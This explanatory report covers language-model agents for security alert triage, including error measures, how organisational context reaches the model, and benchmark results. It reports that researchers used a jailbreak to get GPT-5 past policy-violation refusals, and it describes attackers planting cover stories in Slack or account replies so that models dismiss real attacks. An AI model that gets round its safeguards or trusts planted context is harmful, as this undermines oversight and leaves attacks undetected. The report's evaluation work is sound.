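# Language models in security alert triage: what organisational context adds, and how unverified context leads to missed attacks

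## What security alert triage is and how its errors are counted

Security alert triage is the initial decision whether to close a security alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation. Traditionally, a junior analyst makes this decision in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles its alerts. Some organisations now hand much of the work to language models. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company whose model-based workflow processes tens of thousands of raw alerts a day and leaves thousands for people to sort. An analyst or a model can err by escalating a harmless alert or by closing one caused by a real attack. The second error is more dangerous, but accuracy, the most familiar score for this kind of decision, hides it.

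### From detection rule to verdict

Security alerts start from logs, in which laptops, servers, firewalls and cloud services record events such as sign-ins, program starts and file changes. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects these logs in one place, where analysts search them using a query language. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the queries run either on a schedule or on demand, for instance when someone is investigating unusual activity.

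A detection rule is a standing query of this sort, which the system applies to every incoming record. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) includes one that detects certutil, a tool built into Windows, running with an option that re-encodes a file as plain text. Intruders can use that option to disguise data they are stealing. Administrators also use it for ordinary work, and the rule's author noted in its text that legitimate use would trigger it. Each matching record puts an alert in the analysts' queue.

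Other detections compare behaviour with a baseline. For example, the impossible-travel alert fires when one account is active in two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. Suppose an employee's account signs in from Leeds at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40. A thief may have the password, or the employee may be using a VPN, which routes traffic through another location and masks the real one. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* describes a less obvious innocent cause, in which a phone in airplane mode still counts as connected to the office mail system while its owner flies, then connects again on arrival.

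The alert goes to a tier-1 analyst. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 sorts and prioritises alerts, tier 2 investigates in depth whatever tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 handles major incidents and proactively looks for threats. For the Singapore sign-in, an analyst following Microsoft's guidance would check whether the address belongs to a company-approved VPN and whether the employee has recently travelled there. The analyst would also look at what else the account did, since a large download from the new location would strongly suggest a break-in. If the location makes no sense for this employee, Microsoft advises suspending the account and resetting the password. If the analyst confirms the trip or the VPN, they dismiss the alert. They may have to give a reason for closing it.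 Microsoft made this field mandatory in one of its products, with options such as "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected".

A language model agent can take over the tier-1 analyst's role in triage. The agent is a language model connected to outside tools. The model writes a request, such as a search of the SIEM for one user name within a given hour. Other software runs the search and returns the records as text, and the model then either makes another request or stops. In the test environment that Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the agent starts with only the alert record and must finish with a decision to escalate or dismiss the alert and a written justification.

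### Why most alerts are harmless

The best measurement of a real alert queue comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They studied 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre with a nine-person SOC. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. Of the alerts from 2020 to 2022, about 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule worked as its author intended but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

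That is one SOC with an unusually open network, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for a bank. But Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found signs of a similar pattern when they interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*. One practitioner put the share of false positives at 99%, and the interviews suggested that most false positives were benign triggers rather than faults in the tools.

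Most alerts are false partly because attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even a very accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with formalising this problem as the base-rate fallacy. *STRAL* (2026) calculates that a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events produces 1,000 false alerts per million of them. If there are also ten attack events and the filter catches them all, only about one alert in a hundred is real.

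The rest of the explanation is specific to the organisation, so logs alone often cannot show whether an alert is a real attack. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose customer sold a type of "drop table". Every sale set off the alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data. The analyst had to know what the customer sold to recognise these alarms as false. Another team saw a flood of an unfamiliar type of network traffic and asked the networking staff at the next desk, who did not recognise it either. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC.

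Yang and colleagues faced the same problem on a large scale. Outside firms that the centre had hired to test its defences accounted for 2.7 million alerts, and the researchers could set these aside only because they knew which addresses belonged to the firms. They identified benign triggers by reviewing the alert categories with two SOC analysts, listing exempt addresses and, where that failed, asking users and administrators. They still could not classify about 24% of the alerts. Knowledge about an organisation's people, assets and plans is its organisational context, and alerts like these are the main argument for letting a model read it.

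### Why the two errors differ

A needless escalation wastes analysts' time. Li and colleagues found that a person needs 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert, and the SOC they worked with had hundreds a day that needed manual attention. At 300 alerts a day and 15 minutes each, that comes to 75 hours of work daily. But this error gets noticed, because the analyst who opens the case finds nothing wrong, closes it, and has good reason to complain about the rule or model that sent it.

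A false dismissal is a benign verdict on an alert that a real attack caused. It usually ends the investigation because, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may get no further review, leaving the attack undetected. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats the cost of a false negative (an attack closed) as far higher than that of a false positive (a harmless alert escalated), written as C_FN ≫ C_FP.

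The history of detection rules suggests what happens when people notice only one kind of error. When a rule produces too much noise, its maintainer adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule stays silent. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of rules, and counted 1,642 occasions on which maintainers added exclusions and 304 on which they removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only cover for a particular attack technique. Noise gives someone a reason to act the day it appears, but it is nobody's job to review old exclusions. A triage system whose owners tune it in response to complaints is under the same one-sided pressure, although the study covers edits to rules rather than verdicts on single alerts.

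A SOC cannot avoid missed attacks by escalating everything, because enough needless escalations will eventually cause them too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that staff facing a high volume of false positives may develop alert fatigue and then miss real incidents or respond to them late. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that before customers' card data was stolen from the American retailer Target in 2013, a new detection tool flagged the malware and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where no one acted on it.

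The breach at Medibank, an Australian health insurer, illustrates how long a missed alert can matter. The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, makes the following allegations in its *Medibank data breach alleged timeline infographic*. Around 24 and 25 August 2022, security software on the company's machines generated several alerts, which went to an email inbox of the security operations team. The team did not properly triage or escalate these alerts or the ones that followed. It triaged a high-severity incident on 11 October, nearly seven weeks after the first alerts. Between late August and 13 October, the intruder took about 520 gigabytes of data.

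### The error measures

To count errors, take attacks as the "positive" class and sort every alert into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP), attack alerts that the system escalates;
- false negatives (FN), attack alerts that it closes, which are the false dismissals;
- false positives (FP), harmless alerts that it escalates;
- true negatives (TN), harmless alerts that it closes.

Analysts use "false positive" more loosely, for almost any alert that turned out not to matter. In this report, a benign trigger is a false positive only if the triage system escalates it. Researchers must also decide whether to count failed attacks as attacks. At the supercomputing centre, counting them would raise the share of attack alerts from 0.01% to more than a quarter.

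Suppose three hypothetical triage systems each process the same 10,000 alerts, 50 of which come from attacks. The first closes every alert. The second closes all 9,950 harmless alerts but also 20 of the 50 attack alerts. The third escalates all 50 attack alerts along with 500 harmless ones. The table shows each system's accuracy and its scores on the five measures that matter more for triage, calculated with the formulas Tsegai and colleagues use.

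| Measure | Formula | Closes everything | Misses 20 attacks | Misses none, escalates 500 harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all alerts | 99.5% | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Precision: share of escalations that are attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 100% | 9.1% |
| Recall: share of attack alerts escalated | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 60% | 100% |
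| False-negative rate: share of attack alerts dismissed | FN / (TP + FN) | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Negative predictive value: share of closures that are correct | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Share of alerts sent to analysts | (TP + FP) / all alerts | 0% | 0.3% | 5.5% |

Ranked by accuracy, the only system that catches every attack comes last, behind one that does nothing. Negative predictive value, the chance that a closed alert really was harmless, can also mislead. The system that misses 40% of attacks still scores 99.8%, with 9,950 of its 9,970 closures correct, because harmless alerts far outnumber the 20 attacks it closed by mistake.

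This also means that negative predictive values from different sets of alerts are not comparable. Closing every alert would score about 99.99% on the supercomputing centre's alerts if only successful attacks counted, but 82% on the test set that Tsegai and colleagues assembled, where 225 of 1,247 alerts come from attacks. The false-negative rate is the better guide to what a system misses because it does not depend on the number of harmless alerts. It should be reported with the share of alerts sent to analysts, because a system can reduce its false-negative rate to zero by escalating everything.

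The choice between the second and third systems depends on how much harm each type of error does. The second makes 20 false dismissals and the third makes 500 needless escalations, so the third is better if one missed attack does more harm than 25 needless escalations. At 15 minutes each, 25 escalations take an analyst a little over six hours. Most successful intrusions do far more harm than that, though a SOC without the staff to read 550 escalated alerts might not benefit.

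In daily use, a SOC can measure only some of these numbers. Analysts investigate the alerts the system escalates, so their normal work shows precision and workload. Recall, the false-negative rate and negative predictive value all depend on how many closed alerts were attacks, which the SOC can learn only by reopening closed alerts or hearing of the breach some other way. Small spot checks usually miss these errors. With 20 false dismissals among 9,970 closures, an analyst who rechecked 100 closures at random would find none of them about four times in five.

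Even a perfect recheck would cover only attacks that raised an alert. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert log, four had triggered no network alert, and the SOC learned of them from account owners or other channels. No triage system could have caught those four, so they do not count toward its false-negative rate. To measure that rate, researchers need alerts whose true cause they already know. Tsegai and colleagues got such alerts by replaying recorded attacks and routine traffic through a working SIEM, and they hid the labels from the agents until scoring.

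## What organisational context adds and how it reaches the model

A log can show that an administrator's account switched off a security check at 2 a.m., but it rarely shows whether anyone approved the change. To find out, an analyst has to look through staff records, tickets and chat messages, or ask a colleague. Two software companies, Anthropic and Elastic, have connected their triage models to sources like these. Both report large improvements, although their accounts cover false alarms much better than missed attacks.

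### What the logs leave out

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested how well language models investigate possible attacks using logs alone. Their test set, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some with only ordinary work. About half come from OpTC, a large public dataset from the American defence research agency DARPA. The models read system audit logs, in which the operating system records which programs ran, which files they touched and which network connections they opened.

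In the triage task on the OpTC data, all five models flagged all five attacks, but they also flagged a lot of harmless activity. Of the 145 chunks of harmless logs, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116.

In 19 cases across all the tasks, at least four of the five models raised the same false positive. Researchers read the models' reasoning and found that in 18 of these cases it relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. GPT-5 mini, for example, took a script named "login_keys_64bit.bat" as a sign of password theft. Someone who worked at the organisation could probably have explained the script easily.

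The researchers thought that nobody could confidently label four of the 19 without outside knowledge. The activity included disabling system integrity checks, changing Outlook's anti-spam settings and opening an outbound connection from PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. DARPA's distributors had marked all of it as harmless, but another security team might reasonably have treated it differently.

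Four cases are a small sample, and the models date from 2025. Newer models may be less likely to treat a file name as suspicious, but no model can find an approval in a log that does not contain it. AuditBench may also understate the problem, because the researchers deliberately kept ambiguous activity out of the 25 scenarios they recorded themselves.

They also found that a little guidance helped. Their revised prompts described attackers' methods more precisely and listed common harmless causes, such as temporary files that the system creates. On the task of finding stolen data, these prompts reduced false positives, which raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.12 to 0.62.

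Security teams could already write context into their detection rules, but such rules are hard to maintain. *Classification contextuelle des alertes dans les centres d'opérations de sécurité* (Balde, 2026), a master's thesis from Quebec, gives the example of a rule that fires when any account other than three named ones opens either of two sensitive databases outside working hours. Someone must edit the rule whenever a database administrator joins or the hours change, and other rules may contain copies of the same list of accounts. With a language model, the team can keep such facts in one place for the model to apply to any alert.

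### Anthropic's CLUE

In May 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its own triage system, CLUE ("Claude Looks Up Evidence"). The system handles each alert before an analyst sees it, using Claude to search the company's Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and data warehouses (databases that gather company records for analysis).

Suppose an alert flags an overnight configuration change in an internal service. Claude can search Slack to see whether the team had discussed planned maintenance, query the data warehouse to learn how the service normally behaves, and read the code to see what it does. Claude then assigns the alert one of four dispositions: false positive, true positive, malicious or expected behaviour. It also gives a confidence score, which helps analysts decide where to look first.

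Analysts can also ask CLUE questions in plain English, such as which logins to a given system failed in the past day. A coordinating agent passes the work to several other agents, which run queries in parallel, and then combines their findings. An average session involves 25 tool calls and nearly 11 queries. Anthropic says the process takes three to four minutes, compared with hours for a person.

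The team chooses which tools and data Claude may use but leaves the order of the investigation to the model. The engineers debated writing a fixed playbook early on, but decided against it after seeing that Claude, given only a goal and a set of tools, sometimes found context they would have missed.

The same alert may therefore get a different investigation on different days. Anthropic considers this an advantage because a second attempt may find something the first one missed. But if an alert gets only one investigation before someone closes it, the outcome depends partly on which searches the model happened to try. The system stores a transcript of every investigation, so an analyst can later check what Claude looked at.

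### Elastic's three agents

Elastic sells security software, including a SIEM, and uses it in its own SOC. Its first triage agents saw only the current alert and related logs, and by the company's measure, their verdicts were right about 60% of the time. Analysts found that reading the agents' long summaries took longer than triaging the alerts, so they stopped reading the summaries. In an August 2026 post, Elastic describes how its team kept the same model but changed the information they gave it.

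The process now starts with fixed queries, which ordinary software runs without a model. One fetches the detection rule's investigation guide, a set of instructions from the engineers who wrote the rule. Another uses the email address in the alert to look up the employee in Workday, the company's staff records system. A third collects the cases that analysts closed on the same rule in the past 30 days, with their reasons and notes.

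An agent called the Pattern Finder reads all this but cannot search for more. It works out what share of the earlier cases were harmless, whether this kind of activity is rare or common, and whether the activity makes sense for someone with the employee's job title. Where an earlier AI verdict differed from the analyst's, the agent reads the analyst's notes to see what went wrong. It is instructed to treat the analyst's closing reason as the truth.

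The second agent investigates the alert using the Pattern Finder's results and the guide, and it can run its own searches. It follows the guide and uses general instructions only where the guide has gaps. It also looks for other alerts within five minutes of this one. Its report gives a verdict, a confidence percentage and a reason of at most 50 words. It also covers why the rule fired, whether the history supports the verdict, and what to check or whom to ask for confirmation.

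A third agent writes a short summary of the report, without running searches or making its own judgements. Ordinary software then posts the summary to Slack and the case file. If the analyst agrees, they can press one button to close the case and fill in the closing notes. A person still makes the final decision, although it may take them only seconds.

### Context that raises suspicion and context that lowers it

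Elastic's staff data can make an alert look more or less suspicious. The lookup flags people who joined in the past 90 days or will leave in the next 90, and people in cost centres with elevated risk, such as the help desk. The post does not explain these choices, but likely reasons are that someone about to leave may want to take files and that help desk staff can often reset other people's passwords.

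A job title more often makes an alert look harmless. Running PowerShell commands is ordinary work for a system administrator but would be odd on an accountant's laptop. Sometimes one staff record gives reasons for both less and more concern. A security researcher has good reason to run hacking tools, which would explain many alerts, but Elastic also gives security researchers as an example of a higher-risk group. Elastic leaves the agents to weigh these two considerations.

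The table gives examples of what each kind of context can do, drawn from CLUE, Elastic's pipeline and the context file in Balde's experiment.

| Kind of context | Can lower suspicion | Can raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff records | The job title fits the activity | The employee is new or about to leave |
| Messages and maintenance plans | The team had planned work at that time | The activity falls outside the planned hours |
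| Code and internal documents | The service is meant to do this | The activity does not fit the service's purpose |
| Records of normal behaviour | The account often does this | The account has never done this before |
| Past cases on the same rule | 48 of the last 50 were false positives | Analysts have rarely seen this activity |
| Company policy | One failed login needs no action | A finance employee's password change needs checking |

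Misleading context can cause the model to escalate an alert needlessly, such as when a staff record wrongly shows that someone is about to leave, or to dismiss a real attack because a person's job title makes the activity look legitimate.

Context also tends to be used more for closing alerts than for escalating them. Whatever made the rule fire is already a reason for suspicion, so an investigation is mostly a search for an innocent explanation. For example, Elastic calls it critical context if 48 of a rule's 50 earlier alerts were false. That history does make it more likely that the next alert is false too, but it contains nothing specific to the 51st alert, and some of the earlier closures may have been wrong.

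### How context reaches the model

Context can come from a fixed query, from the agent's own search or from the person whose activity set off the alert. Elastic's rule of thumb is to use a fixed query when the question stays the same except for a variable or two, such as the employee's email address. This is faster and cheaper than using an agent, and every alert gets the same lookup, but the query retrieves only the information its author expected to need. In another Elastic pipeline, fixed queries first close the obvious false positives without using a model, and specialised agents investigate the rest.

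An agent that runs its own searches can follow leads that nobody anticipated. For example, CLUE might find a maintenance plan in a Slack channel that no engineer would have thought to query. But what it finds depends on the search terms the model picks, and any Slack message could have been written by an employee or by someone else using an employee's account.

The person concerned may also give the explanation directly, for example by answering an analyst's message. Sometimes no other source exists. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, some alerts made sense only after the researchers had asked users and administrators. But if someone has stolen the account, the thief may reply instead.

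For the employee whose account signed in from Leeds at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40, a fixed query might return a staff record showing that the employee manages sales in Asia. The agent might then find a Slack message from the employee's account that mentions a week in Singapore. Finally, an analyst might message the employee and get a reply confirming the trip.

The employee's job, the Slack message and the reply are weaker evidence of a trip than they appear. The job makes a trip plausible but does not show that one took place. The message and the reply both came from the employee's account, so a thief with access to it could have written them. Even a genuine trip would not explain how the same account was active in Leeds 40 minutes earlier.

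A fixed query does not guarantee a trustworthy source either. It can fetch a calendar entry that the employee typed, while an agent's search can find an official travel booking. Organisational context from any of these routes is unverified if the system relies on it without checking that it is true, current and about the activity in question.

### What the reported gains measure

Anthropic reports that about a third of its alerts were false positives before CLUE, and that 7% are now. The comparison has no control group, and the post does not give the number of alerts. The mix of alerts also changed, because CLUE examines weaker signals that analysts previously had no time for. The other 93% are not necessarily attacks, because CLUE has a separate category for expected behaviour.

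A fall in false positives is also a poor measure of missed attacks. Suppose analysts used to receive 300 alerts, of which 100 were false positives and 200 deserved attention. If a model closes 85 of the false positives, 15 of the remaining 215 alerts are false positives, or 7%. If it also wrongly closes 20 of the alerts that deserved attention, analysts lose a tenth of the important alerts, but the share of false positives rises only to just under 8% (15 of 195).

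Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed. Its team reviews CLUE's dispositions and tracks disagreements, but it is still working out how often Claude catches things analysts would have missed, and how often analysts catch things Claude would have missed.

At Elastic, the rate at which the model's verdict matched the analyst's closing reason rose from 60% to 92%. This is weak evidence of accuracy when analysts can read the verdict before they choose a reason. Elastic introduced the guides, the staff data, the past cases and the new agents together, so the staff data's contribution cannot be determined from these figures. The past cases alone could also raise agreement, because they show the model how analysts usually close alerts on a given rule, and its verdicts could reproduce their habits, including their mistakes.

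Neither company's post gives a false-negative rate, but one can be calculated from Balde's experiment. The experiment also isolates the effect of context better, because the same model judged the same alerts with and without it. Balde ran simulated attacks and ordinary activity on one Windows and one Linux machine, which produced 55 alerts. Of these, 29 needed investigation and 26 did not. The model was Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B.

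With only the alert, the model escalated 28 of the 29 alerts that needed investigation, a recall of 96.55%. It also escalated seven of the 26 harmless ones. Balde then added a structured file describing a fictional company's working hours, networks, user groups, roles, machines and security policies. With this file, the model made no errors. Balde ran each alert 100 times in both conditions, and the verdicts varied only slightly without the file and not at all with it.

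Seven of the eight errors that disappeared were false alarms. Recall was already so high that the experiment could show little improvement in catching attacks. Even with no misses on 29 alerts, the actual false-negative rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

The file also made the task easier than it would be in a real SOC, because it contained triage rules as well as facts. One rule classed a single failed login as "not-interesting" unless an exception applied. Three of the 26 harmless alerts were failed logins. The model escalated one of them as a possible password-guessing attempt when it didn't have the file, but closed it and cited the rule when it did. Balde had also labelled the alerts with the organisational context in mind, so the labels and the file were likely to agree.

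Another alert shows that a model can have the right context and still misapply it. The alert was for a finance employee's password change, and the model escalated it with and without the file. With the file, the model correctly identified that password changes in finance require verification, but it also classed the change as outside working hours because it happened at 20:07. That time was in UTC, as the alert's identifier shows, and the file placed the company in Toronto, where it was 16:07 on a Tuesday and the working day ended at 18:30.

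Balde's thesis is also inconsistent about whether this alert was harmless, labelling it "not interesting" in the main results table and "interesting" in the appendix. The reported totals of 29 and 26 match only the appendix's label. If the main table's label is correct, the model produced a false positive and its score was not perfect.

A more important limit for real attacks is that everything in Balde's file was true by design, and the simulated attacker could not add to it. The experiment therefore shows what accurate context can do on a small set of alerts. A SOC faces a much harder test when an intruder can post in Slack. Results can also be far worse on a larger scale. In a simulated company in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a model with access to staff and device records removed 90% of false positives but dismissed 31–44% of the attacks that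 reached it.

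## How reliably language models triage alerts in tests and in use

Published tests of language models on alert triage report very different error rates. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, missed 8 of 55 attack alerts. In Canale's simulated company, Google's much newer Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack. The two tests differ in the evidence the model sees, the kinds of attack and how alerts are put together, so these results don't show that the older model is better. Companies that use these models tend to publish how often analysts agree with the model, which is even harder to interpret.

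### Judging an alert from its own text

In the simplest tests, a model reads one alert and gives a verdict without looking anything up. For *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 178 alerts from a laboratory network of six virtual machines. Simulated attacks, such as password guessing and port scans, produced 104 of them. The other 74 came from normal background activity and from staged innocent behaviour, such as an administrator getting a password wrong three times. The models received a short instruction and one alert at a time, without surrounding events or organisational context.

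GPT-4o caught 98 of the 104 attack alerts but also flagged 52 of the 74 harmless ones. The newer GPT-4.1 flagged only 22 harmless alerts but missed 31 attacks. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 67% and 70%, so the main difference was that GPT-4.1 labelled more alerts harmless. GPT-4.5 Preview had a better balance, with 7 missed attacks and 25 false alarms, but OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025.

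A linear support vector machine, a simple statistical classifier that needs very little computing power, achieved a higher F1 score than any of the eight language models. However, Rieger and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of the alerts and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored every alert. This gave it an advantage because it could learn the peculiarities of this one laboratory, while the language models saw no examples.

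*SecAlertBench* uses 8,322 records of real alerts from network monitoring at three large enterprises. The records cover 241 alert types, and at least one alert dates from January 2026. Most show the web request that set off the alert and the server's response. Across 16 models, the average recall was 79.71%, so the models missed about one attack alert in five. They also flagged 44.13% of the harmless alerts as attacks.

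These averages do not show how well the best model did. The benchmark also withholds information that an analyst would have. To protect the enterprises, it replaces the IP addresses with random ones and omits the timestamps, so a model can't tell whether the traffic came from an approved security tester or fell within a maintenance window.

The benchmark also counts failed attacks as attacks. One sample record shows an attempt to exploit a well-known flaw in Log4j, a logging tool. The server rejected the request with an error, but the label is still "Attack". A model can do well on such alerts by recognising hostile text in a request, without working out whether the attack succeeded.

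Attacks make up 30% of the dataset, but the scores appear to come from equal numbers of attack and harmless alerts. The sample command in *SecAlertBench* draws 1,000 of each, and the average F1 score of 70.92% fits that mix. With 30% attacks, the same error rates would give an F1 score of about 56%. A real queue would be much harder. If 50 of 10,000 alerts came from attacks, a model with the same average error rates would escalate 40 of them along with about 4,390 harmless alerts, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated alerts would come from an attack.

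### Supplying the evidence or making the model search

Models do much better when they are given the relevant evidence. Jajodia and colleagues built SIABench, which includes 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic, 55 of them caused by attacks. For each alert, the agent received a recording of the traffic, split into pieces of about 10,000 packets, and could run analysis tools on it.

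Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed one of the 55 attack alerts and flagged seven of the 80 harmless ones. GPT-5 missed three attacks and flagged no harmless alerts. DeepSeek's reasoning model missed four attacks and flagged 12 harmless alerts, while GPT-4o mini missed eight and flagged 34. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both from 2025, did clearly better than the older GPT-4o mini. The sample is small, however, so Claude 4.5 Sonnet's actual false-negative rate could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

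The researchers had also done much of the investigation in advance by separating attack traffic from harmless traffic before generating the alerts. The model mostly had to decide whether one short recording contained an attack, whereas an analyst in a SOC would first have to work out which machine, log and period to examine. Many of the attacks were also noisy, such as traffic floods and repeated password guesses.

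The same agent did worse on longer investigations. In another part of SIABench, it answered a series of questions about each of 25 incidents, such as which address scanned the network or which files the attacker ran. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best results of 11 models, but it answered every question correctly in only eight incidents. Early mistakes often led to wrong answers later. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic could not then analyse it.

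Jajodia and colleagues also found that GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors on some of the material. They got it to complete every scenario with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety restrictions. A SOC would need a more dependable way to stop a model from refusing to examine an attack.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), a study from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared verdicts with and without an investigation. The researchers invented one alert with the text "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with either half an hour of logs from a web server under attack or a quiet half-hour from the same server. They ran four models 100 times on each set of logs.

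At first, each model saw only the alert and a summary of network events, such as total counts and the most active addresses, and none called the attack malicious in any run. In the full workflow, the model could choose up to four prepared log queries, write one of its own and search the text logs for keywords. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third gave the verdict. If the evidence was inconclusive, the process could run once more. The average detection rate with this workflow was 93%.

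Although the starting figure was 0%, the models answered "uncertain" in about two-thirds of the 400 attack runs without the workflow, which would leave the alert for a person. They called the attack benign in the other 34%, mostly because Gemma 3 gave that verdict every time, including on the quiet period. With the workflow, benign verdicts on the attack fell to 7 in 400, or just under 2%.

That is still a large improvement, but the queries may not account for all of it, because the workflow also added the summary step. The attack was easy to spot once a model looked at the logs, which contained 286 failed logins for one user. The investigator's prompt also listed repeated login failures among the behaviours to look for. Running the same case 100 times shows how consistently a model handles that case, but not how it would handle a different attack.

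GPT-5 mini caught the attack in all 100 runs, but it also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on the quiet period, so it would have saved a SOC no work in this test. Across the four models, the workflow correctly cleared the quiet period in 57% of runs.

Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on a later release of the same public log collection. Their agents had to choose what to search for in four days of records, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues had already narrowed the logs to the right server and half-hour. Each of the five existing approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts.

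### Whole attacks in a simulated company

Canale's November 2026 experiment tests triage with a wider range of attacks and with organisational context. It simulates a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources that record about 415,000 events a day. The 26 attack types include misuse of a compromised laptop, abuse of emergency access by an employee and theft of an AI model's weights. The simulation also includes harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

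The language model does not see every suspicious event. Software first combines weak signals about the same person, device or service into a fused alert. It gives each signal a weight w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is the number of times its rule fires per day, so rules that fire often count for less. Each new signal then raises the risk r:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Suppose a rule that fires five times a day gives an unusual sign-in a score of 0.9. The signal's weight is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. If a second signal on the same account, with a weight of 0.4, follows immediately, the risk becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. The system raises an alert at 0.7 if at least two signals support it or one is strong enough alone. Otherwise the risk halves every six hours.

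The model receives the fused alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and context from the company's identity tables. The tables list each person's role, team, usual hours and on-call status, and show whether a device is in the company's inventory. The model outputs a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", a confidence score and a list of the events it relied on. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

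Canale ran two Gemini models on the same simulated period. The scored day and a half included 73 attacks, and the fusion stage detected 39 of them.

| Result | Fused alerts, no model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Precision | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | n/a | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | n/a | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
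| Share of all 73 attacks that reached analysts | 53% | 30% | 37% |

Both models remove about 90% of the false positives, and most of the remaining alerts are real, so analysts in this company would probably be pleased with either. But Gemini 4 also removes 31% of the detected attacks and Flash-Lite removes 44%, and the analysts couldn't tell from their queue that these were missing.

Canale found that every event the models cited was in the material they had received, so they did not make these mistakes by inventing evidence. For real attacks, 56% of the events Flash-Lite cited belonged to the attack, as did 68% of those Gemini 4 cited. This suggests that the models often found the relevant events but misjudged them. Repeating the run would not necessarily have helped, since a second run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts.

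The models' stated confidence was a poor predictor of their errors. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Flash-Lite scored 0.25, the same as a model that always states 50%. Gemini 4 did somewhat better, at 0.18.

With Flash-Lite, removing the identity tables reduced the share of attacks that reached analysts from 30% to 21%, or about seven fewer attacks, while the number of false positives stayed the same. The tables may have helped the model detect unknown devices or people working at unusual hours. Canale tested this only with the smaller model, so Gemini 4 may depend less on the tables.

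Canale also let the models look up recent events and context with tools. With these tools, Flash-Lite passed 47% of attacks to analysts, up from 30%, but its false positives rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Gemini 4 passed 41%, up from 37%, with 9.3 false positives a day. Searching therefore doesn't always lead to more missed attacks than reading supplied evidence, but here it left analysts with more harmless alerts.

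The company is simulated, and the main comparison covers only one short period. Gemini 4 lost 12 of 39 detected attacks, so its actual loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 46%. The simulation also makes triage easier in some respects than it would be in a real company, because it logs every system and its identity tables are complete. In other tests, Canale's models dismissed more attacks when attackers planted cover stories, but lost far fewer in a complete pipeline that limited what they could close.

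### Why the results conflict

The table puts the tests side by side. It counts "uncertain" and "needs review" as escalations, since both leave the alert for a person.

| Test | Share of attacks | Evidence the model had | Models | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 58% | The alert alone | Five OpenAI models from 2024–25 | 5–30% | 30–73% |
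| *SecAlertBench* | Probably 50% | The alert, usually with the web request and response | Average of 16 models | 20% | 44% |
| Jajodia and colleagues | 41% | A recording of the traffic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet; GPT-5 (both 2025) | 2%; 5% | 9%; 0% |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | 50% (one attack, repeated) | Log queries within the right half-hour | Average of four models, including GPT-5 mini (2025) | 2% | 44% |
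| Canale | 57% | Fused alert, events and identity tables | Gemini 4 (2026) | 36% | 10% |

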